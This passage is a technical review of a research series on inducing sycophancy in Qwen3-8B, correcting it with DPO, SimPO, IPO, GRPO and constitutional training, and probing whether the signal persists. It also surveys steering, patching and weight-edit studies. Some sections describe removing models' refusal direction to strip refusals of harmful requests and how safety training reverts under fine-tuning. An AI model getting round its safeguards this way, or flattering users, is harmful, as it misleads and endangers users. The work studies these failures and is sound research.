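For Part 1, JNK234 probed all 36 layers on 3,030 prompts with pressure from the user, keeping different versions of the same question together in either the training or the test set. The induced model's probe had an average AUROC of 0.677 across the DPO model's layers and 0.611 across the base model's.

The table collects the later results. The final column gives the score of a new probe after the researcher removed the first probe's direction. Question marks show transfer scores that the posts do not label as means or peaks. Their placement in the table is based on what the other evidence suggests.

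| Part | Model | Transferred probe, mean | Transferred probe, peak | Fresh probe, mean | Fresh probe, peak | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Base | 0.611 | – | – | – | – |
| 1, 2 | DPO | 0.677 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | SimPO | 0.503 | 0.633 | – | – | 0.731 |
| 3 | DPO | 0.677 | – | – | 0.863 | 0.808 |
| 3 | SimPO | 0.429? | – | – | 0.794 | 0.731 |
| 3 | IPO | 0.365? | – | – | 0.811 | 0.814 |
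| 4 | Base | – | – | 0.767 | – | – |
| 4 | DPO | – | 0.784? | 0.733 | 0.827 | 0.744 |
| 4 | SimPO | – | 0.676? | 0.753 | 0.842 | 0.745 |
| 4 | IPO | – | 0.538? | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.372 |
| 4 | GRPO | – | 0.665? | 0.541 | 0.660 | 0.617 |
| 6 | Base | 0.661 | 0.801 | – | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| 6 | GRPO | 0.651 | 0.723 | – | 0.731 | 0.674 |
| 6 | Constitutional SFT | 0.738 | 0.788 | – | 0.845 | 0.836 |
| 6 | Constitutional DPO | 0.701 | 0.803 | – | 0.877 | 0.713 |

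SimPO's transfer score seems at first to have risen from chance to well above it. JNK234 reported 0.503 in Part 2, 0.429 in Part 3 and 0.676 in Part 4, and described SimPO first as having lost the sycophantic direction and later as a borderline case.

Much of the apparent jump probably comes from comparing a mean with a peak. The paper gives 0.503 as a mean over layers, but the p-value for 0.676 comes from a test on the best layer, which suggests that 0.676 is a peak. The other p-values support this. In ascending order, the four transfer scores in Part 4 and the SimPO peak in Part 2 are 0.538 (p = 0.761), 0.633 (p = 0.154), 0.665 (p = 0.040), 0.676 (p = 0.025) and 0.784 (p = 0.005). The p-values fall as the scores rise, and the one score known to be a peak fits this pattern, as expected if the others are peaks too.

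The peak rose only from 0.633 to 0.676 under SimPO. That was enough to reach the usual threshold for significance, but the p-value of 0.025 means that four of 200 shuffles did at least as well, and GRPO's 0.040 means that seven did. Another 200 shuffles could easily reverse the order of the two p-values.

The 0.429 remains unexplained. The post presents it as though it were the earlier result, but it cannot be the best layer's score, since JNK234 repeats the p-value of 0.154 that went with the peak of 0.633. The 0.429 is also lower than the mean in Part 2. Part 2 gives the same AUROCs as Part 1, 0.677 and 0.611, but reports 99 fewer prompts. Both AUROCs would be unlikely to stay the same to three decimals after such a change, so one prompt count may be wrong or the scores may come from the older run.

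### Where the runs disagree

Fresh probes allow a cleaner comparison between runs because their results depend on no model other than the one they examine. Between Part 3 and Part 4, the peak fell by 0.036 for DPO and rose by 0.048 for SimPO and 0.060 for the induced model. As far as the posts show, the models were the same, so the prompts, labels or fitting must have changed. The resulting shifts are about as large as the 0.066 gap between DPO and the base model in the series' first result. Differences within a single run may be steadier, but that gap needs to be replicated before it can be treated as strong evidence.

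The IPO results changed far more between Parts 3 and 4. In Part 3, the fresh probe peaked at 0.811, and removing its direction did not lower that figure (0.814). JNK234 took this as a sign that the model had spread the information over many directions. In Part 4, the probe peaked at 0.982, and removing its direction lowered the figure to 0.372, which JNK234 took as a sign that a single direction held nearly all of the information. The model's behavioural score was 0.281 in both parts, and the switch from means to peaks can't explain the difference because both sets of figures are peaks.

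The score of 0.372 is also suspicious because a probe with no information should score about 0.5 on new prompts. A score can fall well below that if the removed direction was computed from all the prompts, including those kept for testing. Removing that direction pushes the averages of the two classes together over the whole set, so any difference left in the training prompts has to be offset by an opposite difference in the test prompts. A new probe learns the difference in the training prompts and therefore ranks the test prompts backwards. The posts don't include JNK234's method for computing the direction, so this is only a possibility, but it would make 0.372 an artefact rather than a measurement of the model.

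GRPO's results are inconsistent too. In Part 4, only seven of its 36 layers held a detectable signal, against all 36 for every other model. JNK234 inferred that GRPO had changed the model's behaviour without creating a clear internal distinction between flattery and honesty. In Part 6, the signal appeared in 32 of GRPO's layers, and its peak rose from 0.660 to 0.731. The base model, which was not retrained, went from 36 layers to 31. Part 6 used only 500 prompts, so it should have detected a signal in fewer layers, as it did for the base model. The rise for GRPO suggests that something else in the procedure also changed.

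Part 4 also describes GRPO's information as "maximally distributed", because a new probe kept 93 per cent of the score after removal. If the score is measured from 0.5 instead of zero, the probe kept 73 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for DPO and 72 per cent for SimPO, so GRPO was similar to both.

By Part 6, JNK234 had lost the first induced model and was using a second, with an aggregate of 0.447 instead of 0.467. The original DPO model was gone too, so nobody can rerun the series' first test on the same pair of models.

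The replacement weakens an earlier interpretation of IPO. In Part 3, the IPO model's fresh probe peaked at layer 3, while those of all the other models peaked between layers 17 and 22. JNK234 suggested that IPO had disrupted the later layers so badly that signs of sycophancy had leaked into the early ones. But the second induced model never went through IPO, and its probe also peaks at layer 3. Evidently, either ordinary fine-tuning on flattering answers can produce an early peak, or the peak can fall on an early layer when several layers score almost equally well.

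The new version matters even more for GRPO. In Part 6, JNK234 says GRPO made the deepest internal change because the transferred probe had its lowest mean, 0.651, on the GRPO model. If this was the GRPO model from Part 4, as its identical behavioural score of 0.169 suggests, it was trained from the lost version, whereas the two constitutional models were trained from the new one. A probe from the new version should work better on models trained from that version, whatever the correction method.

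JNK234 notes that GRPO's transfer score hardly changed between the two campaigns, from 0.665 to 0.651. However, the first figure is probably a peak and the second is a mean. The second campaign's peak is 0.723. The suggestion that constitutional DPO changed the model more deeply than standard DPO has the same problem, since it compares constitutional DPO's mean of 0.701 with a standard DPO score of 0.784 that is probably a peak. The transferred probe did slightly better on constitutional DPO whether one compares means (0.701 and 0.677) or peaks (0.803 and 0.784).

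### Whether the reference model limits the change

After testing DPO and SimPO, JNK234 hypothesised that DPO's reference model might preserve the old internal organisation, while SimPO, which has no reference model, could change it freely. The transfer scores fitted this, at 0.677 for DPO and 0.503 for SimPO. The probe weights did too, as those of the induced model's probe had a cosine similarity of 0.210 with those of DPO's and only 0.082 with those of SimPO's.

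JNK234 recognised that two methods were not enough to settle the question, and that it would take a test on a method with a reference model but a different loss. IPO meets that description, and the induced model's probe failed on it in both runs. JNK234 dropped the hypothesis in its original form. GRPO is further evidence against the hypothesis, because it also has a penalty that ties it to the induced model, yet its transfer peak was about the same as SimPO's.

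The hypothesis also depends on a mistaken view of DPO. DPO's loss has no separate penalty for drift from the reference model, but JNK234 compares that model to a rubber band that resists every large change.

The cosines are weak evidence either way. The 0.082 is about five times the typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is about 0.016, though JNK234 describes it as a sign that the two probes have nothing in common. By Part 3, the figures had changed to 0.262 for DPO and 0.069 for SimPO. The posts don't report the cosine between two probes fitted on separate halves of one model's prompts, which would provide a ceiling for these numbers.

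### Whether the shape of the loss explains IPO

JNK234's second explanation is that DPO's training signal fades once a model has learned to prefer the honest answer, so the model can stop changing after a shallow fix. IPO's squared loss grows with the distance from its target, so, on this account, it kept restructuring the model and damaged it. The main evidence is the margin between honest and flattering answers, which reached 35 in the run JNK234 evaluated, seven times the target of 5.

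The reported losses rule out that reading of the margin. IPO's loss is (Δ − target)², and in the posts' notation the target is 1/(2β). For one run with β = 0.5, JNK234 reports a loss of 0.06 and a margin of 40:

target = 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 1

|Δ − 1| ≈ √0.06 ≈ 0.25, so Δ lies between about 0.75 and 1.25

If Δ were 40, the loss would be 39² = 1,521

The run with β = 1 has the same problem. Its target is 0.5, and a loss of 0.03 means Δ is within 0.17 of that target. A margin of 33 would give a loss of 1,056, so the loss and the margin must measure different quantities.

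One reading fits all four runs. Suppose the training software reports the margin as β times Δ, summed over every token of an answer, but computes the loss from averages per token. Dividing the margins by β then gives the summed change:

| β | Learning rate | Reported margin | Summed Δ (margin / β) | Target | Summed Δ / target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 35 | 350 | 5 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
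| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 19 | 38 | 1 | 38 |
| 1.0 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 | 33 | 0.5 | 66 |

If a run has reached its target on every token, the last column should equal the typical length of an answer. For three runs, it is 66 to 80 tokens, which is plausible given the answer lengths reported in Part 5. The exception is the run that JNK234 describes as too slow to finish in one pass, which got about halfway. This is an inference from the numbers, and the posts don't confirm it.

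If this explanation is right, IPO reached its target rather than overshooting it. The target was very large, because a gap of 5 per token adds up to 350 over an answer, nearly five times the 71.3 that DPO reached. The honest answers' log-probability fell from −154 to −256 during this run, so the flattering answers' log-probability must have fallen by about 452 to produce a Δ of 350. A change this large could explain why the old probe failed and why accuracy dropped from 0.616 to 0.466. It would also explain why IPO changed the model most, even though its target seemed the most modest when the loss formulas were compared.

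The gradient of IPO's squared loss falls to zero at its target, so a run with a loss of 0.06 had nearly stopped changing the model. To separate the effect of the loss's shape from the effect of the size of the change, one would have to train with DPO and IPO to the same Δ and then compare the probes.

JNK234 combined the two explanations in a grid, with the reference model on one axis and the loss shape on the other. Each cell held at most one method, and one cell was empty. The runs also differed in many other ways, including learning rate, length and number of passes, so the grid could describe the three results but not explain them.

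### Whether online sampling explains GRPO

In JNK234's GRPO setup, the model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a reward model trained on the 3,074 pairs scored them. The researcher proposed that this freedom to explore lets the model find a new way of writing that makes the old sycophantic features irrelevant. This would explain why the GRPO-trained model behaved very well and showed almost no detectable signal.

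The second half of that combination did not last, since the signal was back in 32 layers by Part 6. The first half, good behaviour, did not require exploration, since Constitutional DPO, which learns from fixed pairs, behaved as well as GRPO (0.166 and 0.169). Exploration alone did not ensure good behaviour either. When JNK234 replaced the reward model's graded scores with a simple pass or fail, GRPO still sampled its own answers but ended at 0.312, because all eight answers received the same score in half of the groups and the model learned nothing from them.

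JNK234 offers the related explanation that constitutional DPO succeeded because its rejected answers came from the induced model itself, while those in standard DPO came from outside generators. In Part 1, however, the researcher says that Qwen3-8B wrote the sycophantic answers that the induced model was then trained on. If so, the rejected answers in both methods would have been close to what the induced model would write.

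GRPO's transfer score may be low because its remaining lapses were difficult to predict with any linear probe. In Part 6, the transferred probe peaked at 0.723 on GRPO, and a new probe trained on GRPO reached 0.731. In Part 4, the two figures were 0.665 and 0.660. The transferred probe therefore did about as well as a new one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that GRPO had rotated the sycophantic direction away. For IPO in Part 4, by contrast, the transferred probe reached 0.538 and a new one 0.982. SimPO falls in between, with 0.676 and 0.842. Re-encoding looks most likely in IPO and SimPO.

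### What survives the label problem and the base control

In every post, the labels come from each model's own behaviour, so a transfer score can change when different prompts cause lapses, even if the hidden states stay the same.

The corrected models did lapse on different prompts. SimPO gave the right answer in 54 per cent of the cases that the induced model had got wrong, and in 216 of 1,817 cases it was right where both the base and DPO models agreed with the user. Its mean transfer score of 0.503 is lower than the base model's 0.611, so the correction did more than undo the induction. It may have moved the encoding, or it may have left a different set of lapses that the old direction did not predict. The DPO model's lapses may instead resemble the induced model's more closely than the base model's do, which would raise its score above the base model's even if both models encode sycophancy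 in the same way. Scoring every model against the induced model's labels would separate these possibilities, but the posts do not include that test.

The base model is a demanding control because it was already sycophantic. When a user asked which sport uses the terms House, Hogline, Hacks and Button, and suggested ice hockey, the base model agreed and invented hockey definitions for all four terms, although the correct answer is curling. The DPO model did the same. Part of what remains after DPO on such a question was therefore present before sycophancy was induced.

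Part 6 shows how much of the signal this may account for. The induced model's probe peaked at 0.801 on the base model, slightly above the base model's own probe at 0.789. No corrected model beat that by more than 0.002:

| Model in Part 6 | Mean transfer above the base model | Peak transfer above the base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.010 | −0.078 |
| Constitutional DPO | +0.040 | +0.002 |
| Constitutional SFT | +0.077 | −0.013 |

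Constitutional SFT had the highest mean excess, but it was still much more sycophantic than the base model. A partial correction should leave traces, so this result is weak evidence about whether sycophancy persists in models that answer well. Constitutional DPO is more informative because it behaved well, but its excess of 0.040 comes from only 500 prompts. Part 4, the run with the most corrected models, has no transfer score for the base model, so its DPO score of 0.784 cannot show persistence.

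The original comparison is therefore the best evidence for persistence in the series. If 40 per cent of the 3,030 prompts had sycophantic labels and every prompt served as a test case, Hanley and McNeil's formula would put the 0.066 difference about 4.5 standard errors from zero, treating each mean as if it came from one layer. If only a fifth of the prompts were test cases, the difference would be about two standard errors from zero. So sampling error is less of a worry than the other limitations. The result comes from one training run, the labels differ between the models, nobody has checked it against a text-only baseline or probes for unrelated properties, and the DPO model no longer exists.

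Some findings hold up better. Fresh probes predicted sycophantic answers after every correction, although for GRPO they barely did so in one of two runs, and the wording of the prompts may have helped. The induced model's probe worked better on DPO than on SimPO, and better on SimPO than on IPO, in every run that included them, though the reason remains unknown. The evidence also supports JNK234's later view that the induction mainly strengthened something the base model already had. Other claims depend on results that changed in a later run: that SimPO removed the old direction, that IPO spread the information out or concentrated it, and that GRPO left almost no trace.

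An outside experiment avoids some of these problems. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO to reduce the sycophancy that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B already had. The user was right in half of the 1,000 preference pairs, so the models couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma. A sham version used the same prompts but swapped the preferred and rejected answers at random.

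In each model, Pandey fitted a probe to detect whether a user's suggestion was wrong and tested it on plain true and false statements. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, and the sham training changed it by at most 0.002. The labels depend only on the prompts, so a change in the model's behaviour cannot alter them.

The test set had only 100 true and 100 false statements, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. Pandey set a margin of 0.05 in advance for calling the scores equivalent, but overlapping confidence intervals don't show that the true difference is within that margin. The sham may also be a weak control, because training on random preferences pulls the weights in conflicting directions and probably changes the model less than training on consistent ones.

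The experiments also transferred the probe between two tasks within one model, never from an induced model to a corrected one, and the sycophancy had not been deliberately trained in. After DPO, the model kept its ability to tell that a claim is false. It needs that ability to correct users, so the ability should survive even a correction that completely removes its habit of agreeing with them.

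## Whether the remaining signal affects behaviour

A linear probe can't show whether the model still uses the remaining signal, as *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* acknowledges. Testing this requires altering the model or its hidden states and measuring the effect on its answers.

### Why a model might not use a decodable signal

Later layers respond to only some directions in a hidden state. In a simplified picture, they turn the hidden state h into a score r · h for the flattering answer, where r is a fixed vector. Adding εw to h, where w is a probe's direction, then changes the score by ε(r · w). If w is perpendicular to r, the score stays the same, however well the probe separates the cases.

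Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. Both are +1 before a flattering answer and −1 before an honest one, but later layers use only the first. A probe that reads only the second number has an AUROC of 1, yet deleting that number does not affect the answer. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would weight the two numbers equally. Removing its direction sets both numbers to zero and does affect the answer, even though the second number plays no role in it.

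A signal can also influence a model without changing its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* measures this with multiple-choice questions. The model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user will suggest, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

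Suppose a model's original answer leads the user's answer by 1 in log-probability, and the user's claim shifts that difference by 2 in the user's favour. The model then switches to the user's answer. If a correction raises the initial lead to 4, the model keeps its original answer, even though the user's claim shifts the log-probabilities as much as before. Post-training had this effect in the study. A causal test on a corrected model should therefore record log-probabilities as well as answers.

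The signal may even help the model resist agreeing with users who are wrong. Pandey computed a direction from the difference between prompts in which the user states a wrong belief and prompts in which the belief is right. Removing that direction raised agreement with wrong users from 10.5 to 100 per cent in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey silenced a small set of attention heads that carry the signal. Sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. Accuracy was just as stable in Qwen3-8B, but at 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give on an even mix of true and false statements. The signal apparently marks the user's claim as wrong, and the model needs it to disagree.

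Pandey also compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same pretrained weights but newer post-training. Sycophancy fell tenfold, yet the heads still carried the signal, and removing the direction had a larger effect than in the older model. The persisting signal seems to have kept the newer model honest. Because the comparison includes everything Meta changed between the two releases, it cannot show which part of the training reduced the sycophancy.

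### Removing the direction while the model answers

The most direct test is to delete the probe's direction during the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into an answer. The formula is the same as for refitting a probe, but the later layers compute the answer from the altered hidden state. Researchers often delete the direction at every layer, because a later layer might otherwise restore it.

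If a corrected model's remaining flattery decreases more than the base model's, then something left over from the induction was contributing to the lapses. If flattery increases, the signal was helping the model avoid flattery, as in Pandey's experiments. If flattery doesn't change, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might not use the signal, or it might carry the same information along other directions, as JNK234's refitted probes suggest. JNK234's DPO model still flattered often enough for such a test to show a reduction.

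Deleting a direction from the hidden states can steer the model. If the states have an average value of 5 along that direction, setting each value to zero shifts them by 5 on average. Replacing each value with the average avoids this. The test also needs a comparison with deleting random directions that account for an equal share of the hidden state, since any deletion of that size might disturb the answers.

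In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements incorrectly. A probe on the model's hidden states at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but removing the probe's direction at that layer changed the model's answer on only 18.1 per cent of statements.

They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to find which parts of the direction mattered. One set of 16 features contained those most closely aligned with the probe. Another contained features that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the model's choice between "True" and "False", as estimated from gradients. A third came from a procedure that also accounted for how active each feature was.

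| Features removed (16 in each set) | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the probe and active | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Aligned with the probe and influential on the answer | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the influential features did, but changed only half as many answers. A feature's weight in a probe therefore poorly predicts its effect on the model, at least at this layer of this model.

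The experiment provides weaker evidence about deception. In one run, the model initially answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing the influential features changed 86 of those answers to "False" (12 per cent) and 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True" (4 per cent). Tiwari and colleagues take the difference between 86 and 4 as a sign of causal control, but there were far more "True" answers to change. The model was also rather poor at following the instruction to lie. It answered 40 per cent of the statements correctly before the removal and 33 per cent after it, so the features may affect a general inclination to answer "True" more than a decision to deceive.

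### Adding the direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, h′ = h + αd. If flattery increases, the model can respond to the direction, but this doesn't show that it relies on the direction in ordinary use, since a large enough α can force behaviour that a model would never show without steering. Comparing several models at the same α is more informative. If a corrected model starts to flatter at a value that hardly affects the base model, the induction has probably left behind something that responds to the direction.

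The July 2026 experiment on greatest common divisors, which also used Qwen3-8B, compared a sycophantic model corrected by training on reflections with an "inoculated" model. The inoculated model's training examples included an explicit instruction to praise the user and agree, which was meant to teach it to flatter only when told to. The researchers dropped the instruction at test time. In ordinary tests, the inoculated model agreed with wrong users about 5 per cent of the time, nearly as rarely as the reflection-trained model.

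Steering affected the two models very differently. At layer 18 and the highest dose, sycophancy rose from 0 to 46 per cent in the inoculated model but only from 0 to 4 per cent in the reflection-trained one. The untrained Qwen3-8B stayed near 1 per cent. Subtracting the same direction from the uncorrected sycophantic model reduced its rate from 77 to 56 per cent, so the direction accounted for some, but far from all, of its behaviour.

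The reflection-trained model more closely resembles a corrected model, because the researchers first made it sycophantic. On 100 prompts, its 4 per cent is barely distinguishable from the untrained model's 1 per cent. It could still flatter users when instructed always to agree with them, as its sycophancy then rose from 0 to 37 per cent. The same instruction raised the inoculated model's sycophancy from 12 to 97 per cent. The reflection-trained model also disputed more than half of the users who were right, and this general tendency to disagree may have counteracted the steering. Neither model went through preference optimisation, so the results do not indicate how a DPO model would respond.

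### Copying hidden states from the induced model

Chaudhury used activation patching to compare two Llama models. The same method could test for persistence by replacing the corrected model's state h_C at some layer with the induced model's state h_I. If the corrected model then flatters, its later layers can still turn that state into flattery, so the correction must have acted at least partly in earlier layers.

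Copying the whole state doesn't show which part of it matters. To test the probed direction, a researcher would copy only the component along it:

h′_C = h_C + [u · (h_I − h_C)]u

If this restored the flattery, but copying random directions did not, it would be much stronger evidence than any AUROC that the signal the probe detects affects the behaviour.

The choice of layer affects what a success means. Copying the induced model's whole hidden state into the corrected model after the final layer makes both models predict the same next token, as long as they use the same output vectors, so a success there is trivial.

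In the greatest-common-divisor experiment, the researchers copied the sycophantic model's hidden states into the other models at three middle layers. Sycophancy rose from 0 to 3 per cent in the reflection-trained model and to 5 per cent in the inoculated one. It also rose in the untrained model, so these small increases may not come from anything left over from training. The researchers therefore do not claim to have found a sycophantic state that transfers between models.

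The choice of layers may explain the negative result. *When Truth Is Overridden*, which uses patching to study how user opinions produce sycophancy, describes a shift in output preferences in the late layers and a deeper divergence in the hidden states. If the arithmetic model's flattery also depended on the weights of its late layers, a patch in the middle layers would miss that part of the mechanism. Patching at several depths would test this. JNK234 mentions patching only as a future experiment, so no comparable result exists for the DPO model.

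### Changing a single weight matrix

Researchers can also intervene on the weights themselves. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into simple parts, ordered by strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and produces output along one direction u, scaled by σ. Reducing σ₁ weakens the strongest part and leaves the others unchanged.

Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that editing the dominant part of one MLP matrix controls sycophancy in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Weakening that part reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, according to Noël's *Belief Without Justification*. Strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts. The edit failed in Mistral-7B-v0.3, where sycophancy seemed to depend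 on many parts of the matrix's spectrum.

These effects are large and are stronger evidence about causes than a probe's score. They do not establish that the matrix stores a separate habit of flattery, because the dominant part of a matrix probably affects many behaviours, and Noël found that stronger compression also weakened other abilities. The result is compatible with Pandey's evidence about attention heads, because an answer depends on a chain of components and changing any of them can alter the answer.

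Noël studied ordinary chat models, not ones with a planted and corrected behaviour. Applying the same edit to a base, an induced and a corrected model could identify a surviving mechanism without a probe. If the induction had strengthened the dominant part and DPO had left it strong, the edit should change the corrected model's probabilities more than the base model's.

### The relearning test

JNK234's only test of whether the behaviour returns involved more training. The researcher fine-tuned the DPO model and the base model for 50 steps on the same sycophantic data, with the same adapter settings, learning rate and order of examples, and measured both models every five steps. By step 5, the DPO model had a "sycophancy gap" of 0.280. The base model reached only 0.255 by step 50, after about one pass through the data.

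The post does not define this gap or give its value before relearning. If the gap were the aggregate score, the numbers would show almost no relearning, because the DPO model started at 0.268 and the base model at 0.256. JNK234 writes that the DPO model's gap "jumps" to 0.280, which suggests a different measure with a lower starting value. Without that value, we cannot tell how much of the gap appeared during the five steps.

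Even if the DPO model did start near zero, its fast relearning has a simple explanation that does not involve the probed direction. Its weights still contain the sycophantic change, so retraining only has to offset enough of the correction, whereas retraining the base model has to produce the whole change, which originally took 147 steps. If the correction works mainly by changing the first few words of an answer, a small update could be enough. Fast relearning therefore shows that the corrected weights are close to weights that produce flattery, which could be true even if the old probe scored at chance.

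JNK234 describes probing and relearning as independent methods that reach the same conclusion. Their measurements differ, but both compare a descendant of the induced model with a model that was never induced. Any similarity inherited through the weights could raise the probe's score and speed up relearning, without one causing the other.

The relearning data adds another complication, because it consists of the same answers that JNK234 used for the induction. The DPO model had also seen many of them as rejected responses. It might therefore recover particular examples faster than it would learn to flatter on new questions. Several further runs would help to separate these explanations:

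| Missing control | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Relearning curves for the SimPO, IPO, GRPO and constitutional models | Whether relearning is slower where the old probe works less well |
| DPO applied to the base model without any induction | Whether DPO itself makes flattery easier to learn |
| Induction with honest answers, followed by the same DPO | Whether familiarity with the questions is enough |
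| Training the DPO model on an unrelated habit | Whether it learns everything faster than the base model |
| Relearning on new questions and flattering answers | Whether a general habit returns or only memorised examples |
| Repeated runs, with measurements from step 0 | How much the speed varies, and where each curve starts |

The curves for the other corrected models would be especially useful. JNK234 built the IPO model from the same sycophantic weights as the DPO model, but the old probe failed on it. If the IPO model also became sycophantic again within five steps, the shared weights would explain this better than the probed direction. If it took much longer, the probe might be tracking something relevant, but IPO probably also moved the weights further, which could explain the delay.

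A more direct test would be to penalise movement along the probed direction during relearning and see whether the behaviour returns more slowly. This would need comparison runs that penalise movement along random directions instead, because any restriction on training could slow relearning.

### How a suppressed behaviour can return

A behaviour can return without training first undoing the change that suppressed it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed the refusal direction d from five chat models by editing the matrices that write to the hidden states:

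W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

Setting a = 1 removes all of the edited matrix's output along d, while smaller values only weaken it. The edit reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data to see whether the effect would last.

After supervised fine-tuning, the refusal rate rose back to 61 per cent, even though only about 0.1 per cent of the training examples contained refusals. The models had lost 69 per cent of the edit's effect. After reinforcement learning, the refusal rate was 7 per cent. Glass and colleagues caution that the two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the difference is not evidence that reinforcement learning generally preserves edits better.

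Fine-tuning left the edit itself almost intact. Glass and colleagues compared how strongly the weights wrote along d before the edit, after it, and after fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 (edit intact) to 1 (original strength restored), recovery averaged 0.010 for the refusal edits after supervised fine-tuning and 0.004 across all runs. It did not correlate significantly with recovery of the behaviour.

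Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restored refusals by working around the edit. This is plausible, but they measured weights, not the resulting hidden states. A small update can have a large effect if it responds mainly to harmful prompts, much as tiny weight changes halved toxicity in Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 study. Such an update could restore a refusal signal along d while hardly changing the overall measure. Repeating the steering after fine-tuning would have shown whether the restored refusals still depended on the old direction, but Glass and colleagues did not do this.

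The study gives a reason not to assume that a corrected model retrained to flatter is using its old sycophantic mechanism. Retraining could reactivate that mechanism, but it could also produce flattery in another way and leave DPO's correction largely in place. Probing the relearned model and then removing the old direction would help distinguish these possibilities, but JNK234 reports neither test.

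Relearning on flattering answers is also a harsh test, because developers more often fine-tune a model on data unrelated to the suppressed behaviour. Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning* that such harmless training still tends to move a model back towards an earlier state. They studied safety-trained chat models, which can become more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

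The earlier state they had in mind was a model that could chat but had not yet learned to refuse. No such checkpoint was available, so they approximated it by lightly training pretrained models on helpful conversations. They then defined a reversion direction as

v_rev = μ_H − μ_S

where μ_H is the average hidden state of the helpful-only model on a set of harmful prompts and μ_S is that of the safety-trained model. A probe's direction separates two kinds of prompt within one model, whereas this direction separates two models on the same prompts.

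Poppi and Lukas fixed the direction and their test in advance, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on instructions, mathematics and structured data in five new runs. Net movement along the reversion direction made up 29.5 per cent of the total distance the average hidden states travelled between saved checkpoints, against a 95th percentile of 6.8 per cent for a randomised comparison. Most of the movement had other causes, but the drift towards the earlier state was much larger than chance would explain.

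They also changed the training objective to oppose or encourage this drift. The table gives the share of unsafe responses after 100 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Drift opposed | Ordinary fine-tuning | Drift encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 42.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2% | 9.9% | 17.2% | 33.8% |

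The order was the same in three further models, but a control weakens the case for this particular direction. When Poppi and Lukas opposed movement along five random directions instead, unsafe responses fell by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction in the same set of runs. They respond that ordinary training follows the reversion direction and that they could predict its effect beforehand, but could identify the useful random directions only afterwards. This supports the claim that the drift accompanies the loss of safety, but not that the direction is the only or even the main cause.

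A planted behaviour would allow a cleaner test, because the earlier states are real checkpoints and need no approximation. A researcher could fine-tune a corrected model like JNK234's on harmless data without flattery, then measure whether its hidden states move towards those of the induced model or the base model.

Poppi and Lukas suggest that a model drifts back because its earlier, broader training outweighs a later, narrower change. The sycophantic induction was itself late and narrow, so their reasoning seems to imply that any drift under further training would be towards the base model rather than the sycophantic one. Constitutional DPO left the model less sycophantic than the base model, so this drift could make it more sycophantic even if nothing from the induction remained.

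## Evidence from toxicity, refusal, deception and emergent misalignment

The Qwen3-8B series covers only sycophancy, so its results could be specific to that behaviour. Studies of other behaviours also report that an unwanted property can still be decoded after training against it, but the property may be a concept, knowledge or a tendency.

A model represents a concept if its hidden states distinguish, for example, insults from polite remarks. It retains knowledge if its hidden states encode the content of answers it declines to give, such as a stereotype about an occupation. It retains a tendency if certain prompts or a little more training produce the unwanted behaviour more readily than they would in a model that never had it.

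Correcting a behaviour usually means trying to remove only the model's tendency to produce it. A model can represent toxicity very well without producing toxic text, as a toxicity classifier does. A linear probe can score highly in all three cases, so the control and the labels matter more than the score.

### Toxicity

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) applied DPO to Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic online comments, and DPO trained it to prefer the least toxic response over the most toxic one. They chose these pairs using a text classifier in one run, a linear probe in another, and a group of ten probes in a third.

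They tested the trained models with transferred "held-out" probes, which they had fitted on the original model but not used in training, and with new probes fitted on each trained model. Before training, 23 per cent of the responses were toxic.

| What chose the pairs | Toxic responses after DPO | Transferred probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
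| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

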